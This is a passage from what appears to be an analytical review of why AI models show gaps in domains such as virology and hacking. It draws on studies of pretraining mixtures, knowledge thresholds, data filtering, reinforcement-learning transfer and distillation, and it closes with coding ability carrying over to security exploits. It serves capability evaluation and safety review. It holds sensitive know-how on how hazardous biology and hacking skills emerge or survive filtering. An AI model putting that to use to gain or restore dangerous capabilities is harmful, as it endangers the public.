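|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 trillion | 2.25 trillion (15%) | 12.75 trillion | 5 billion | 0.033% |
| More code, same size | 15 trillion | 6 trillion (40%) | 9 trillion | 3.5 billion | 0.024% |
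| More code, larger run | 21.25 trillion | 8.5 trillion (40%) | 12.75 trillion | 5 billion | 0.024% |

The model loses about 30% of its virology text if the training run stays the same size, but none if the developer enlarges the run to 21.25 trillion tokens. At 28.5 trillion tokens, the size of GLM-5's run, a mixture with 40% code would contain 6.7 billion tokens of virology, more than the original did. Developers often train new models on more data than old ones, so the share of code and the amount of biology text can easily both increase.

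The calculation assumes that every other source shrinks equally, but developers can choose which sources to cut. In the run that stays at 15 trillion tokens, the extra code replaces 3.75 trillion tokens from other sources. The amount of virology might hardly change if those tokens all come from pages in languages the developer cares little about, but most of it could disappear if they come from academic papers. For comparison, all the academic PDFs in Olmo 3's mixture came to only 0.8 trillion tokens. A reviewer would therefore need to know which sources the code replaced.

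Two models can also train on the same number of tokens and learn different amounts. Five billion tokens might be five billion distinct tokens, or one billion repeated five times. Some model designs also learn more than others from the same text. Ai2 (2026) reports that its newer Olmo Hybrid matches Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens.

### When facts are too rare to learn

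Models don't learn facts in simple proportion to how much they train on them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this by training models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The researchers then gave the trained model the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

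A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text. It began to improve steadily only once they passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached about 80% at a 40% share. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

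Extra training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having a limited capacity, M, which training spends wherever it most reduces prediction errors. Let r be the biographies' share of the training text and p the frequency of each fact within that share. Spending one more unit of capacity on the biographies reduces the average error by rp. Spending it on web text reduces the error by (1 − r)s(M), where s(M) is the benefit of one more unit of capacity for predicting web text. The biographies are worth learning only when

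rp > (1 − r)s(M).

The benefit s(M) shrinks as a model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Larger models can therefore afford to learn rarer facts. When r is small, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is roughly proportional to

1 / M^(α + 1),

where α describes how quickly errors on web text fall as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency gave 1.15. At that rate, a model twice the size can learn facts less than half as common.

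Tests of real models also provide some support for this. Gu and colleagues asked the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families questions about people and things with Wikipedia articles, using page views to estimate how often each fact appears online. Larger models in a family generally answered reliably about less popular subjects than smaller ones did.

In the virology example, the larger run still gives the model 5 billion tokens of virology, but this theory makes that less reassuring because each virology fact is about 30% rarer relative to everything else. By Gu and colleagues' exponents, the model would need to be about a third larger to make up for this. The estimate is rough, because the theory describes models trained until more training no longer helps. A model in a shorter run also needs to see each fact enough times, so the absolute count still matters.

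Gu and colleagues point out that real text mixes facts of very different frequency and difficulty, so each fact may have its own threshold. A model is therefore unlikely to lose a whole subject at once. If virology's share of the pretraining data falls by 30%, the model should still learn the textbook facts but miss some of those that were barely common enough before. Practical advice that people seldom write down would be among the most likely to be lost.

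How often and how concisely the text states a fact also affects whether a model learns it. In one experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, discarding almost half of the biographies raised recall across the full set from near zero to about 40%, because the model trained on the remaining ones more often. In another, which used real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added short summaries of the key facts. Summaries equal to 10% of the original text raised the number of facts learned fourfold, and summaries equal to 30% raised it twentyfold. A small, repetitive collection of biology text could therefore teach a model more facts than a large and varied one.

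These thresholds also cast doubt on choosing a mixture with tiny models, as Gu and colleagues note. Practical virology may be far too rare for a model of 30 million parameters to learn, so adding more of it won't improve that model's scores and the method will assign it no value. If the measured exponent held up to 32 billion parameters, which is a long extrapolation, the larger model could learn facts roughly 3,000 times rarer. Chen and colleagues found that small models rank mixtures in much the same order as a model with a billion parameters, but they compared averages across many tests, which could easily hide a wrong ranking for one narrow field.

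### Knowledge depends on size more than coding does

Besides the mixture, the balance between model size and amount of training text can leave a model short of facts. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text at nine compute budgets, using models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for coding.

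To test whether their mixture had caused this, Roberts and colleagues varied it at the smallest budget. Their standard mixture was 58% knowledge-rich text, 20% code and 22% other material. They varied the knowledge-rich share between 22% and 85% and, separately, the code share from about 11% to over 80%. Each skill improved with more text of the relevant kind, but the effect was much clearer for code. They suspect this is because knowledge is scattered through many sources and hard to label. When code and knowledge had equal shares, knowledge still favoured larger models, perhaps because facts are harder to compress than code.

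A developer who picks a model's size by how well it codes may therefore choose one with too few parameters for factual knowledge. At the smallest compute budget, the best size for the same skill varied by more than 30% depending on which text Roberts and colleagues used to measure progress. The variation was smaller at the three largest budgets, but still above 10%. All of these runs were small by current standards. By the same formula, GLM-5's training took over 2,000 times as much compute as the largest run, counting only the 40 billion parameters GLM-5 uses for each token.

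Focusing on code can weaken a model's knowledge of biology without changing the share of biology in its training text. A reviewer would see a low biology score, and the developer would truthfully say it built the model for coding. But a larger model trained on the same mixture might not have this weakness. Meta's Code World Model, which scored below some much larger models, may be an example.

### When code displaces other text

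Early studies of code in pretraining often had trouble separating the effect of code from the effect of more data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) cites a study by Ma and colleagues that credited code with improving scientific reasoning. But that study trained its model with code on about 42 billion tokens and its model without code on about 26.5 billion.

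Petty and colleagues dealt with this by running two sets of experiments, which match the two cases in the virology table. In the first, they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from zero to 90%, so that code replaced ordinary language. In the second, they kept 132 billion tokens of language and added code until it made up half the total. They compared the models from the second set with others trained on the same total number of tokens but no code. Aryabumi and colleagues published a similar study at about the same time, but they kept the total fixed in all their comparisons.

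Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters and repeated each run from five random starting points. Training on more code improved results on arithmetic and on tasks with formally structured answers, but could harm results on tasks that required knowledge of the world or of grammar. Because the models were tiny, the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a modern system.

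More recent evidence comes from the mid-training of Olmo 3, when Ai2 tried two lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens alongside the balanced one it eventually chose. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The other increased all three and left out question-answering and instruction data.

| Mid-training mixture | Science questions | Other multiple-choice questions | Free-form questions | Mathematics | Code |
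|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Heavy on mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Balanced | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Training on the mixture heavy in mathematics and code raised scores in each of those fields by about 4 points compared with the balanced mixture, but lowered them by about 4 points on science questions and 7 or 8 on the other questions. This phase accounts for less than 2% of Olmo 3's training tokens, so changing a small share of the data late in training can have a disproportionately large effect.

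The model may not have forgotten anything. Ai2 included question-answering data partly to help the model draw on knowledge it already had. The code-heavy mixture contained none of this data, so scores may have dropped partly because the model lacked practice at answering questions. A developer who saw such a drop on a biology quiz might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the facts.

The finished models come closer to the pattern a developer might report. The table below compares the 32-billion-parameter base models of Olmo 3 and its predecessor, OLMo 2.

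| Test | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| MMLU science and technology questions | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 62.2 | 53.8 |

Olmo 3 is much better at code and mathematics, and better at science and technology questions, but it does worse on both medical tests. The 7-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern, though their medical scores fell by only 1 or 2 points. These scores fell even though medical and laboratory knowledge was among Ai2's priorities when it chose its tests.

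The two generations differ in many ways besides the amount of code, including the collection of academic papers, so the comparison can't establish a cause. Medical exams also don't test wet-lab biology. Still, the comparison shows that factual knowledge in one field can decline while a developer's models improve overall.

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found a related pattern in security. It tested models from 2025 and earlier on questions from professional security certifications, which usually have a pass mark of around 80%. The best models passed on general networking, but the highest score on questions about configuring one vendor's products was 62.4%. Only one model passed on a formal standard for the security of industrial control systems, although many passed on general industrial security concepts.

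Keppler and colleagues note that the more specialised material is rarer in web text, which would fit Gu and colleagues' thresholds, but they didn't count how often it appears in any model's training data. Their questions came from websites where candidates tend to share the items they found difficult, which may exaggerate the weakness. Thin training data might still have caused a real shortfall, but the shortfall affected every model they tested, so it wouldn't show up as a residual.

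### Removing a subject on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and number of tokens, but removed text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. Any consistent difference in biology knowledge must come from the data. Comparisons between finished commercial models can't isolate the effect of the data, because those models differ in almost everything.

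The filter started with a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on hazardous biology. For the strongly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the 500-billion-token main phase of pretraining and 9.4% from the 50-billion-token final phase. For a second model, they filtered the main phase in the same way but used a classifier in the final phase to keep documents that looked harmless, so they removed only about 5% there.

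The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of the multiple-choice biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing would get a quarter. The models trained on filtered data scored lower, and on a fill-in-the-blank version they did no better than chance. Their scores on common-sense and language tests, and on the parts of MMLU outside biology, did not decline overall. A reviewer who calculated a residual for these models would find a domain gap with a known cause, the data filtering.

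The gap also persisted through further training. Extra training on encyclopedia articles, with no focus on biology, left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. The models resisted relearning the material even when trained on up to 300 million tokens of text directly about it. So later training in other fields won't necessarily supply factual knowledge that pretraining left out. The experiment didn't test practical skill, and it used base models with no instruction training.

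Neglecting a subject removes much less of its text than deliberate filtering does. In the virology example, raising code from 15% to 40% of the mixture still left the model with 70% of its virology text. To cut that text to a twentieth by adding code alone, at the same run size, code would have to make up almost 96% of the mixture. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much to miss as little as possible, and their filter searched the whole collection for one subject. A developer who just favors code leaves papers, textbooks and web pages about biology in the rest of the mixture. Adding scientific papers to improve the model's reasoning probably adds more biology as well.

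*Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that missing text can cause a large and selective gap, but not that a moderate change of emphasis will. Given Gu and colleagues' thresholds, a moderate change could matter if many of the relevant facts were barely common enough to learn. It is unknown how many facts in practical virology are that close to the threshold.

A model that never learned certain facts can still use them if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find much the same information itself, so a low score on a test without search may be a poor guide to what the model could do with search.

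However, O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that someone with no expertise could easily answer them after reading the abstract. The results therefore show only that filtered models can find an answer in a text they are given, which is much easier than working out why an experiment failed when no single passage contains the reason.

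## How the choice of reinforcement-learning tasks shapes what a model can do

Working out why an experiment failed takes knowledge and practice at reasoning, and developers supply much of that practice through reinforcement learning. A developer who blames reinforcement learning for a low biology or hacking score is claiming that the model practised mathematics and code but not that field. This explanation works only if practice in one field does little to improve a model in others. In experiments on fairly small models, practice carried over well to some skills and hardly at all to others. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or makes it better at using the ones it has.

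### One round of training

In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task, often 8 or 16. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

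Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the others at the same task. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, A, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, so training takes many rounds.

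If every attempt at a task fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that task. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each task. If it has a 10% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed at least once on 81% of tasks. That falls to 15% if its chance is 1%, and to under 2% if its chance is 0.1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no signal, and argues for a curriculum to get past this.

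Partial credit can also help. Li and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles so hard that it rarely filled in every cell correctly. Training collapsed when only perfect answers earned a reward. Rewarding the share of correct cells worked better, and accuracy peaked at 38.6% before declining. On an easier set of puzzles, the all-or-nothing reward worked best.

### Fields without a cheap checker

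Developers started with mathematics and code because a program can check millions of answers at little cost. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) went beyond these two fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 tasks in six fields. For mathematics, logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do), a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For coding tasks, it runs the model's code against tests. Science answers were often too open-ended for these checks, so Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether each response agreed with a reference answer.

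One research team started with 232,000 science questions and kept 3,600, or under 2%, compared with about a third of its mathematics questions. These figures exaggerate the shortage of usable science questions, because the team took random samples from some large sets and filtered science more strictly, as both the questions and the checker were less reliable. Still, mathematics is the easiest place for a developer to find a lot of practice tasks quickly.

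Checks on code have flaws too. According to *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. The paper suggests this is one reason its models gained less from reinforcement learning on code than on mathematics.

Where good answers can take many forms, a developer can write a rubric, which lists what an answer should contain, and have another model grade responses against it. Another option is a reward model, which learns to score responses from examples of earlier judgements. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) trained one on pairs of responses to search tasks, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

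σ(score of A − score of B).

This is the function σ from item response theory, applied to two responses instead of a model and a task. Both methods depend on the grader's knowledge of the subject. A grader with little knowledge of virology will sometimes reward confident nonsense, which trains the model to produce more of it. Practical laboratory work is even harder to grade, because checking an answer properly requires an experiment.

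The kind of reward can matter more than the subject of the tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the two separately in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models improved substantially on open-ended tasks only when trained with a reward model. With a checker, their performance on these tasks levelled off whichever prompts they practised on. In mathematics and code, practising on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model worked nearly as well as practising on mathematics with a checker. So a high mathematics score doesn't prove that a model practised mostly mathematics, and a poor score on open-ended biology questions might reflect how the developer graded the practice tasks.

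### Does practice in one field help in others?

The choice of tasks can cause a domain gap because reinforcement learning doesn't improve every skill equally. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. The training raised scores by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in other fields. Models trained this way on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on tests that depend on knowledge of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

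Those 18 models differed in many ways besides their practice tasks, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 knowledge questions. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on either one lowered scores on the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, which is "structured" in mathematics and code, with definite logical steps, while law or medicine takes broader knowledge and more judgement.

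The copy of the model trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues think fields such as law and medicine have too little in common for training in one to help in another. If so, training on general science might do little to improve a model's performance in virology.

The 18 models vary widely around these averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points both in its own field and elsewhere. The median changes, +1.7 in practised fields and −2.5 in others, have the same signs as the averages but are smaller. Some of the scores also seem to reflect a formatting problem more than a lack of knowledge. A finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing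 would score far higher than either figure, so the model probably gave most of its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

Cheng and colleagues found more transfer, but only to certain fields. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one field at a time. Training in other fields raised the models' scores in mathematics, code and science, though by less on the harder mathematics and code tests. Scores on logic, simulation and table questions rose substantially only when the models were trained on those skills directly. Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that this is because pretraining covers mathematics, code and science heavily.

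They also compared a model trained on all of Guru with three models that other groups had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Two of those three were trained mainly on mathematics, and the third on a wider range of science and technical subjects.

| Test | Guru (six fields) | General Reasoner (science and technical) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
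| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.8 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 36.0 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The mathematics models scored almost nothing on the Zebra puzzles, which require working out an arrangement from many clues, but came within 5 points of Guru on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Among the 32-billion-parameter versions, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Guru on science, by 55.7 to 50.6. Leaving a field out of reinforcement learning can therefore leave one skill close to zero and another almost intact. These experiments didn't test biology skills separately, but results on exam-style biology questions might resemble those on GPQA-Diamond, while results on laboratory troubleshooting might be more like those on the puzzles if pretraining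 includes little of it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Domains Interact*, using a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters and 5,000 tasks per field. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Practice field | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
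| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The pattern matches Guru's, but practising mathematics may have taught the model no science. It raised the model's score on GPQA's science questions by 9 points, from about 11% to 19.6%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably learned to give its answers in the expected form more often. Practising science raised the score to 36.9%.

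The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% in a later test, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%, about the same as guessing. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%. Two developers could therefore use the same tasks in a different order and get very different science scores.

Training a model on mathematics can also make it worse at coding, although developers often group the two together. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model and one already trained to follow instructions, on two sets of mathematics tasks, separately and together. The average coding score fell in all six runs, by between 2 and 38 points. When they added coding tasks to the mathematics, the base model's coding score rose from 67.5 to 75.1. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* found that training on mathematics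 helped with code, but its models were choosing the best of several finished solutions rather than writing programs.

Formatting may account for some of the harm too. Li and colleagues tested one of their puzzle-trained models with several templates (the standard wording around each question). Its score on a coding test was 3.0% with one template and 64.4% with another. That difference, which came from the test set-up alone, is larger than the harm in any of the six mathematics runs.

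In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on Guru's mathematics tasks. The models improved on new mathematics problems, both easy and hard. Their coding and science scores barely moved, and the larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles. The science result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that training on other subjects improves science scores. But Cheng and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its average score across all their tests, which favours checkpoints that transfer well. Tan and colleagues' science test also had only 200 questions, so it could easily miss a gain of a few points.

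Training on mathematics tasks can open a gap between a model's expected and actual scores in another domain, even if it doesn't lower the actual score. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, models trained on mathematics and code tasks hardly changed on knowledge tests, but their mathematics and code scores rose. Most general indices would therefore lead a reviewer to expect a higher biology score from these models.

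### Drawing out or adding

These results add to a dispute among researchers over whether reinforcement learning mainly draws out skills stored in pretraining or can also add new ones. The answer affects how reassuring a low score is. If a model scores low in biology only because its training didn't draw the skill out, someone might still get it by letting the model try many times or by training it a little further. The model is more likely to lack the skill altogether if it could only have learned it through reinforcement learning that it never received.

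Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning that raises the chance per attempt to 60% makes the model far more reliable, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

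In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and found a sound solution to 24 of them.

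*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same view. It looked at 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and according to the paper, long training can bring modest real improvements in reasoning.

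Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods their model knew. They made up arithmetic problems that used symbols in place of the usual numbers, so that the model couldn't simply rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They taught some copies of the model to work forwards from the starting value, others to work backwards from the result, and others to do both. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning on longer problems. None of the copies invented a new method. The forwards-only copies levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backwards-only copies at about 50%. Those that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited each problem.

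Factual recall seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models recalled facts more reliably after reinforcement learning when they had up to 64 attempts at each question, but their lead over models without that training shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Reinforcement learning had mostly made stored facts easier to recall. For virology, this suggests that it could improve a model's use of what it learned in pretraining but would help much less with facts that pretraining left out.

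The evidence that reinforcement learning adds skill comes mostly from tasks that pretraining covers thinly or that combine several steps. Cheng and colleagues found that trained models could solve Zebra puzzles that the base models couldn't solve even with many attempts. On a mathematics competition, their 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up with its own.

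Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it on 200 questions. They then tested it on questions that take two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original solved 77. The trained model solved 5 questions that the original had missed and missed 1 that the original had solved. This difference could easily be chance, since on mathematics problems without the tool the trained model gained 3 and lost 3. Zhai and colleagues claim that training gave the model new capability, but that fits poorly with their finding that training shifted the model towards search strategies it already had and mostly improved how it used the results.

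Reinforcement learning may help most with combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the models could already have solved the chains with enough attempts.

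A model's earlier training also affects what reinforcement learning does to it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and found that scores rose for both 1 attempt and 32 attempts. When the same model first learned from supervised examples, reinforcement learning raised its score for 1 attempt but lowered it for 32. Many of the studies that found reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, including some of Yue and colleagues' coding experiments, started from models that already had supervised training. Supervised training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments started from base models.

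*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) gives the best explanation so far of why reinforcement learning sometimes adds new abilities and sometimes only makes existing ones more reliable. The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had practised. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but did not enable them to solve new ones. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations increased what the models could solve in 128 attempts, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning can therefore add new abilities if the tasks are at the edge of what the model can do, but not if they are too easy.

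In a second experiment, they set the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar kind of story and varied how often simple problems of that kind appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skill to the new stories when those stories made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it did, even for the hardest problems. Like the thresholds Gu and colleagues found for facts, this means that a small change in the pretraining mixture could determine whether later practice in a field helps. The 1% figure won't apply to large models, which can learn from much rarer text.

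*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) turns this into a test that a developer could run before reinforcement learning. The developer would check how often the base model produces a complete solution, and whether it can do each step when given only that step. A model that sometimes produces complete solutions mostly needs practice. One that can do the steps but not combine them needs help combining them, and one that can't do the steps needs more teaching first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some could do every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during practice. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, reinforcement learning worked.

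A model that scores low in biology after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might do well with a little practice in biology, or it might lack knowledge that practice can't supply. Giving the base model many attempts at each biology question would help to distinguish these cases, provided that someone can check the answers.

### Small models and few tasks

All these experiments are small by the standards of frontier training. The models had between 100 million and 72 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Cheng and colleagues' transfer runs used 3,000 tasks per field, and Hu and colleagues used 40,000, whereas Beam was trained on nearly a million.

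Studies of agents, which act in an environment over many steps, use even less variety. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five environments, including a mock web shop and a crafting game. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) used four, one of them a text-based simulation of a science laboratory. With so few environments, a model can easily learn habits that suit only those. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in 1,000 artificial environments covering everyday situations, and the agents did well on three benchmarks outside that set.

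It isn't clear how a model's size affects these results. Tan and colleagues' larger models lost more skill at logic puzzles, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in practised fields than in others. But Cheng and colleagues' larger model gained more from reinforcement learning on hard mathematics, and Beam improved at web browsing before it had practised it. If variety makes practice carry over to other fields, a frontier model trained on a wide range of tasks should be less likely to have a large gap just because its developer left out one field. A developer who blames such a model's gap on a left-out field would need better evidence than these small experiments.

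### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation avoids the main weakness of reinforcement learning because the student model imitates the teacher's answers instead of having to find correct ones itself. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not, even when the base models had many attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews both sides of the dispute, takes this to suggest that real gains in capability come from new knowledge.

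A student model's skills depend on which questions the developer asks the teacher model. If the developer collects a million answers about mathematics and code and none about virology, the student gains much of the teacher's skill in mathematics and code, but its knowledge of virology probably stays close to what it learned in pretraining. The student can also inherit the teacher's weaknesses. A teacher that is poor at security will give poor answers to security questions, no matter how many the developer asks.

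The data will also lack whatever the teacher refuses to answer or its provider blocks. SecureBio found refusal rates of 35–90% on some sets of biology questions. At those rates, a developer who sent 10,000 such questions would get 1,000 to 6,500 answers. If the developer discards the refusals, the student learns less about the most sensitive topics, even though nobody intended that. If the developer keeps them, the student may learn to refuse, and could then score low on questions it is able to answer.

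We can infer this from how distillation works, but not how large the resulting gaps are. Providers mostly block hazardous questions, not ordinary biology, so a student model could still learn a lot of relevant science from its teacher. It also keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, though imitation can damage some of that. When Zhai and colleagues trained a copy of their model to imitate worked solutions to the same 200 search questions, the copy lost 7 of the 100 linked-search questions that the original could solve and gained only 3. Those solutions came from existing annotations, not a teacher model, but a small, narrow set of teacher answers could plausibly have the same effect.

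## Offensive security: when coding ability carries over and when it does not

Training on code is a natural explanation for a low biology score but an odd one for a low hacking score, because hackers attack software. Several models released in 2026 provide a better test of whether coding ability carries over to hacking than the small transfer experiments do. Their results suggest that it carries over well to finding software flaws, but much less reliably to turning those flaws into working attacks.

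### What hacking shares with programming

To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how data moves through it, run the program and interpret what goes wrong. Repairing ordinary bugs takes the same skills. Security also has checkers that are easy to run, which most of biology lacks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a standard tool reliably separates real memory errors from imagined ones. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Firefox, all 112 bugs it sent to the browser's developers were real. A developer with environments for coding can therefore add security tasks fairly easily.

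General ability can also outweigh specialised training. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's security lab, compares small models on 15 security benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, a general model, averaged 72.0%. Three models that other developers had trained for security scored lower, with averages between 62.9% and 68.5%, probably because they started from older, weaker models. These benchmarks mostly test security knowledge and analysis, so they are less informative about attacks.

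The strongest case that coding ability carries over to hacking is Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking. They attribute its hacking abilities to broader gains in coding, reasoning and working independently, and add that these gains also made it better at repairing flaws.

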